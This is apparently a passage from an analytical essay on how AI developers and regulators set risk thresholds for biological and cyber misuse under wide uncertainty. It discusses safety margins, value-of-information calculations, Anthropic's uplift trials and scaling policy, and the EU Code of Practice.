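Cyberattacks are so frequent that uncertainty about their number comes mainly from not knowing what share is reported, rather than from small samples. Suppose the authorities receive 10,000 reports of ransomware in a year. Chance variation in that number is under 2% either way. But if victims report somewhere between 3% and 30% of attacks, the true number is anywhere from 33,000 to 333,000. Collecting ten times as many reports would reduce the chance variation but would not narrow the tenfold range.

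The missing reports are not a random sample either. A company may keep a ransom payment quiet to avoid losing customers, for example. Companies that do report a loss have to decide whether to count staff time, lost sales or the security system they bought afterwards. Security firms and insurers hold better records, but mainly about their own customers, who probably have better defences than average.

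Attempts are even harder to count than successes, because there is no agreed definition of an attempt. An analyst could count every automated probe of a company's network, or only the cases in which an intruder followed up. Counting every probe gives far more attempts and a much lower success rate. Multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate still gives the same number of successes, as long as both figures use the same definition. An analyst who takes the number of attempts from a firewall vendor and the success rate from an insurer may be wrong by several orders of magnitude, because the two sources may define attempts differently.

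Trends are easier to measure than levels. If victims report the same share of attacks each year, twice as many reports means twice as many attacks, whatever the share is. Changes in reporting rules or better detection would make this comparison unreliable. Even a real rise in attacks doesn't measure uplift, because investigators who find a break-in often can't tell whether AI helped. Defenders are using AI too, which might hold losses steady while attackers become much more capable. A tenfold rise in yearly losses would still stand out, but a rise of a fifth could easily be hard to distinguish from the effects of these other changes.

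### The most that one measurement can do

In the example with three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the product's 90% interval spans 3.5 orders of magnitude. If an analyst learns one input exactly, the other two still give an interval of 2 × √2, or 2.8 orders, so a perfect measurement removes only about a fifth of the spread. Learning a second input narrows the interval to 2.0 orders, and learning the third removes the rest, so each measurement narrows the interval more than the one before it.

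A rough measurement of one input is nearly as useful as an exact one. If the analyst learns one input to within a factor of three either way, the product spans 3.0 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.8 if that input is known exactly. The rough measurement therefore achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction in spread. Measuring all three inputs this roughly would cut the spread to about 1.7 orders, well below the 2.8 from measuring one exactly. Several rough studies may therefore be a better use of a research budget than one very precise trial.

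The crude studies help little if they are only possible for the inputs that matter least. Radicalization accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the threshold derived from Righetti's model. Learning its value exactly would cut the threshold's uncertainty from a factor of about 15 either way to a factor of 4, while learning the other three inputs exactly would only cut it to a factor of 10.

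RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, makes a similar point about the whole path to an attack. Guerra says it's "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on snapshots of particular steps. Measuring those steps more precisely doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the unmeasured ones.

### Which input is worth measuring

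So far we have judged a measurement by how much it narrows a range. A developer may care more about whether it would change a decision. The value of information is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the developer learned an input before making it:

**value of information = average cost of the best choice made now − average cost of the best choice made after learning the input**

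A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard to its AI system. The safeguard would cost $30 million a year and prevent all the harm the system would otherwise add. Attacks without AI do either $100 million or $10 billion of damage a year, with equal probability. There is an 80% chance that the system would increase this damage by half and a 20% chance that it would have no effect.

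1. The average baseline damage is $5.05 billion, and the average increase is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The expected added harm is about $2 billion a year, so with no further information the developer should buy the safeguard.
2. Suppose the developer learns the baseline. If it is $10 billion, the expected added harm is $4 billion. If it is $100 million, the expected added harm is $40 million, which is still more than $30 million. The developer buys the safeguard either way, so this information is worth nothing.
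3. Suppose the developer instead learns the uplift. One time in five there is none, and the developer saves $30 million. This information is worth $6 million a year.

The baseline is uncertain by a factor of 100 and accounts for most of the variance in added harm, but measuring it would be a waste of money. Measurement would be worthwhile if the safeguard cost $100 million. There would be a 50% chance of finding that the baseline is $100 million, in which case the developer would skip the safeguard and accept an expected $40 million of harm, saving $60 million.

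| Input learned | Share of variance in added harm, alone | Value if the safeguard costs $30 million | Value if it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline damage | 66% | $0 | $30 million a year |
| Uplift | 17% | $6 million a year | $20 million a year |

A variance share, like those from the earlier sensitivity analyses, doesn't reflect the cost of the safeguard, so a developer can't use it to decide which study to pay for. The value of perfect information also overstates what a real study is worth. A $1.9 million trial would look like a bargain next to a value of $6 million a year, but it wouldn't be one if it had a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect and the result was out of date by the time anyone could use it.

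The survey by Parry and colleagues allows a rough version of this calculation for the laboratory trial. They asked the forecasters to imagine repeating it with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. If a regulator demanded stronger safeguards once the risk passed 1%, only the second result would trigger the demand. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so by these forecasts another trial would almost certainly leave the regulator's decision unchanged. The trial would be more valuable if the limit were 0.5%, because the 25% result would then be enough to trigger the demand.

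The forecasters may be too confident about this. They predicted that 27% of the AI group in the first trial would succeed, about five times the true figure. They then forecast a result for 2026 very close to one obtained with 2025 models. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved, a success rate above the forecast is more likely than the survey suggests, and another trial would be more useful.

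## Setting a threshold when the range stays wide

A developer has to set its threshold before anyone has narrowed the uncertainty in the inputs. On Righetti's figures, graduates' laboratory success rate could rise by 3.2 percentage points before the risk rose by one epidemic per thousand years, but the 90% interval runs from 0.22 to 47 points.

Experts agree that thresholds should allow for this kind of uncertainty. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with a list of statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.38 for the statement that thresholds should account for uncertainties, and 1.23 for the statement that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking. The average was 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such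 as a ban on deployment. The experts mildly favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.54), though those from the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

### A safety margin

The simplest response is to set the threshold at a low percentile of its range instead of the median. Choosing the percentile once, at the end, avoids the compounded caution that comes from using a cautious value for every input. The table applies this to the graduates' threshold and shows how many people a trial would need to detect the permitted rise from a 1% baseline.

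| Percentile of the derived threshold | Permitted rise | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 3.2 points | 385 |
| 21st | 0.85 points | 3,100 |
| 10th | 0.40 points | 12,000 |
| 5th | 0.22 points | 36,000 |

The 21st percentile is in the table because it is the right choice for a limit on *expected* risk. If a system sits exactly at the median threshold, its expected added risk is 3.8 times the limit, because the cases with many attackers dominate the average. Dividing the median by 3.8 brings the expected risk back to the limit. When risk is proportional to capability and the uncertainty is lognormal, the rule is

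**threshold = median × exp(−σ² ÷ 2)**

where σ² is the variance of the threshold's natural logarithm. So part of the margin follows from the limit itself, and only caution beyond that is a matter of taste. The margin grows quickly, though. If the threshold were uncertain by a factor of 100 either way, the analyst would have to divide the median by about 50.

A large margin can put the threshold below systems that are already on the market. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gave a pooled uplift of 1.4 times, which adds 0.4 percentage points to a 1% baseline. That increase is nearly twice the 5th-percentile threshold. But the trial was also consistent with no effect, and settling the question would take a trial with 36,000 people per arm, which is not feasible. A developer that adopted the 5th-percentile threshold therefore could not test whether its systems had already passed it.

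Something similar has happened with a simpler threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes the Virology Capabilities Test and sets the threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored above that. It described the test as saturated and relied on other evidence. This was reasonable, since a test that every recent model passes cannot distinguish between them. But it also shows that a developer is likely to stop relying on a threshold that its existing products have crossed.

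The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The Code covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose large-scale risks. In *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin", and may proceed only if it is.

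The margin has to be "appropriate" and to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The danger itself may change, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, for instance if someone gets around them or switches them off.

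None of the Code's examples includes the number of attackers, the input that matters most in Righetti's model, although the wording on assessments is broad enough to cover it. Past accuracy is also hard to use because there are few past assessments to check. One is the forecast of the laboratory trial, in which the median forecaster overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. The Code also accepts purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", for which a margin is hard to define.

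CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must define it in advance. This stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a launch, but the company can still choose a lax level at the outset and then add a generous margin. An outsider can therefore learn little about how cautious the company is from the margin alone.

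*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a more definite rule. The margin should match the measurement error in each area of risk and be larger in the higher tiers, where a developer should also need stronger evidence to shrink it. Without that evidence requirement, a company could loosen its own threshold by claiming narrow intervals. The rule would also make biological thresholds stricter than cyber ones wherever the biological estimates are less certain, even if the best guesses of harm were the same.

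Anthropic removed a fixed margin, a "6× buffer", from its testing rules in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed between current models and a capability threshold. The buffer could only have protected against misjudging how close a model was to the threshold. It would not have been enough if the threshold itself was ten times too high.

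### Two lines with a band between them

A single threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, which the evidence may not support. British nuclear regulation uses two thresholds, one above which risk is unacceptable and one below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

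Schuett and colleagues found that experts supported each part of this scheme, with scores of 1.25 for an upper line, 0.91 for a lower line and 0.90 for the duty in between. But the statement that there should be two tiers of risk thresholds scored only 0.02, with many experts neutral or unsure. The statement that there should be more than two tiers scored 0.50, so some of the doubt was probably about the number of tiers.

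The word "grossly" makes decisions in the band less sensitive to error. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and the best guess is that it prevents $50 million in harm, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $500 million. If "grossly" means that the cost is more than ten times the benefit, the developer must buy the safeguard even at the bottom of that interval, because $30 million is less than ten times $5 million.

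Anthropic's test of how much Claude helps people plan a biological attack also has two thresholds, but it is vaguer about what Anthropic must do when a result falls between them. Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. An uplift of 5 times or more would mean "significant additional risk", and 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable.

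Anthropic attributes both numbers to its "threat analysis" but gives no derivation in the system card. It says its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model, but it does not present the model. Readers therefore cannot tell which risk threshold the numbers correspond to, or how far they would move if there were ten times as many attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that planning exercises are much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios, and says it used a similar threshold anyway to be conservative.

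The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times for the older Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 was therefore below the lower line, where the stated rule treats the risk as acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result close enough that it could not rule out needing stronger safeguards.

The uncertainty in the trial's scores supports that caution. Anthropic reports the two scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Either way, it includes 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the lower line.

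In practice, the trial could only test the lower line, because no model could have reached the upper one. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been an uplift of 4 times, short of the required 5. Anthropic also gives the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the two forms of the upper line agree when the control group scores 20% and the AI group scores 100%.

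Two virology tasks in the same card also have a band, from 50% to 80%, in which a score requires more evaluation. A score below 50% rules out the need for the stronger safeguards, and a score above 80% indicates that they are needed. The table lists these results with those of the planning trial.

| Test | Lower line | Upper line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, uplift | 2.8 | 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
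| Virology task 1 | 50% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | 50% | 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

Opus 4 scores below the band on one test, above it on another and inside it on the third. Sonnet 4 scores inside the band on both virology tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. The thresholds did not determine that decision. Other evidence, including the opinions of outside testers, supported it, and it may well have been right.

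A margin would not have fixed this. The lower line allows an increase of 1.8 over no effect, and Sonnet 3.7 had already reached 0.53. Any margin that divided the allowed increase by more than 3.4 would have put the line below a model already on sale. Making the band as wide as the 90% interval for the graduates' threshold would not work either, because it would include almost any system that helps at all. A band covering the middle half of the distribution, about 1.1 to 9.6 points, is more practical, but there is a one-in-four chance that the true threshold lies below it.

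### Acting before the threshold is shown to be crossed

The Opus 4 decision followed a third approach, in which the developer acts when it can no longer show that a model is *below* the threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not the model had been shown to need them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from running them.

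The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and AI classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers, initially only for biological weapons. Anthropic was still assessing whether Opus 4 needed them and said it might return to the weaker standard. It has not loosened them since, and in its July 2026 policy it commits to maintaining or improving them.

Whether early action makes sense depends on what it costs. In the simplest case, the developer should act when

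**probability that the threshold is crossed > cost of the safeguard ÷ harm it would prevent**

Uncertain inputs are much less likely to change the decision to act early when the safeguard is cheap than when it is expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and would prevent $2 billion in expected harm if the system has crossed the threshold. The developer should act once the probability that it has crossed exceeds 1.5%. If the estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of ten either way, that cutoff moves to 0.15% or 15%, so a developer who thinks the probability is 40% would act in every case. If the only response is instead to halt a product at a cost of $1 billion a year, the cutoff becomes 50%, and the same error moves it down to 5% or up to a point where halting is never worthwhile.

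Anthropic expected its classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests. By this standard, those burdens are small. Pausing a model's development merely because nobody could rule out a danger would be harder to justify, since tests seldom rule anything out. Even the mid-2025 laboratory trial could not rule out a rise of 3.2 points.

Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It requires that a well-funded team be able to use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people. Neither definition includes a probability of attack or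 a number of expected deaths.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it added protections for both. Two weeks earlier, it had revised the definition of CB-2 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The new wording may be better, but changing a threshold shortly before a verdict loses some of the benefit of fixing it in advance. The verdict on a later version, Mythos 5.1, rested largely on the opinions of a few experts.

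A proposal from the same month would add intermediate warning levels below thresholds like CB-2, because it is harder to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold than that it hasn't. Evaluators can rule out a crossing if the model falls short at one stage of developing a weapon, but to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, they need to believe that it can help with every stage, and they cannot ethically test the whole process. Suppose there are six stages and the evaluators are 90% sure that the model can help with each one. If their doubts are independent, they should be only 53% sure that it can help with all six. Uncertainty about the stages thus favours a verdict of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

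Warning levels would apply to single bottlenecks, using results a developer can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Once a model passed a level, the developer would have to justify not adding safeguards, rather than having to justify adding them as it does now. The proposal leaves others to define the levels.

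A risk model can help to define warning levels. In Righetti's rough check, laboratory success depends on 14 hard steps, and a 1% overall rate corresponds to 72% reliability at each. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall rate would rise to 1.4%. With four steps solved it would be 3.7%, just under the 4.2% that the illustrative limit allows, and with five it would be 5.2%. A developer could set a warning level at two solved steps to leave some time to prepare. But if radicalization is ten times higher than Righetti estimates, a single solved step exceeds the limit. Some steps are also easier than others, and solving an easy one might hardly change the overall rate. Uncertainty about attackers affects warning levels as much as it affects the final threshold. If the levels are too low, the developer will respond to false alarms, the "crying wolf" that Clymer and colleagues warn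 about.

### Using the model only for comparisons

An analyst who distrusts the totals can still ask which safeguard cuts the risk most. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", in which a developer estimates how much each safeguard reduces risk and what it costs, then chooses from the list. In their made-up example, a technique cuts misuse by 10% for $500,000. This comparison requires only relative effects, so, like the Reactor Safety Study's ranking, it can be right even if the totals are wrong.

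In Righetti's main scenario, for example, AI adds about 43 attacks per 1,000 years by people without biology PhDs and 6 by people with them. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, one that blocks all the help AI gives to the first group and one that blocks all the help it gives to the second. The first safeguard would prevent about seven times as many attacks.

An error that affects only one group can change the ranking of the safeguards. If PhDs alone are ten times more willing than Righetti estimates, which is the top of his interval, the safeguard for PhDs prevents 60 attacks and becomes the better one. If his estimates of willingness for PhDs and for everyone else were wrong independently, the chance of a reversed ranking would be about 16%, far smaller than the chance that his total is wrong by a factor of three.

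A comparison can't establish whether the better safeguard is good enough. Righetti's estimate of the added risk in this scenario is 1 percentage point a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10. A safeguard that removes 90% of that risk leaves 0.1 points, which is the illustrative limit, but the range runs from 0.01 to 1, or from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit. At the top of the range, the developer would need to remove 99% of the risk to meet the limit, so the uncertainty that made the threshold hard to set also makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards must be.

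Developers also compare new models with old ones. For one test of creative biology, Anthropic had no clear threshold, so it treated a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a new model was safe enough. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which models cross an important line unnoticed because the changes are gradual. If each model is 20% more capable than the last and is accepted as comparable, the fifth new model is about 2.5 times as capable as the original. Always comparing with the same old model avoids this drift, but the developer still has to decide how large a total increase to allow.

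For risks whose estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", Caputo and colleagues would define the tiers by scenarios instead of numbers. The top tier is the full version of a harmful scenario, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. Where that is also impossible, they would base the tiers on capability. They do not say how large the error bars must be to count as unacceptable. In their illustration of numerical tiers, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. An estimate with a hundredfold range, like Righetti's for added risk, would not fit within one such tier.

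### Giving up a fixed level of risk

The last option is to stop promising that risk will stay below a fixed level. Anthropic did this in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, though uncertain inputs were not the reason. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

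Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

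The policy still uses estimates of absolute risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report that analyses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If industry-wide risk is high and the company argues that its own models add little, the report must also describe how its competitors compare. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report. Anthropic also still promises to delay in some cases. For example, if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

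The collective action argument is strongest when competitors would go ahead anyway. Suppose rival systems already add 1 percentage point of epidemic risk a year and a careful developer would add another 0.05. If the careful developer withdrew, the total would fall only from 1.05 percentage points to 1. But judging each company by what it adds can excuse all of them. Suppose two companies offer equally capable systems without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. Removing either system alone leaves the risk unchanged, so each company can truthfully say it adds nothing, even though together they account for all of the added risk.

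The change also replaces some uncertain inputs with others. A comparison with competitors depends less on the number of attackers, but it requires estimates of what rival systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and rivals have reasons to conceal both. Weighing risks against benefits requires estimating the benefits too, which Caputo and colleagues consider even harder to measure than the risks. If risks and benefits are each uncertain by a factor of ten either way and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 26 either way.

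A developer that has signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has less freedom to make this trade. The Code lets it proceed only if it has determined that the risks from its own model are acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer still chooses what counts as acceptable. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy.
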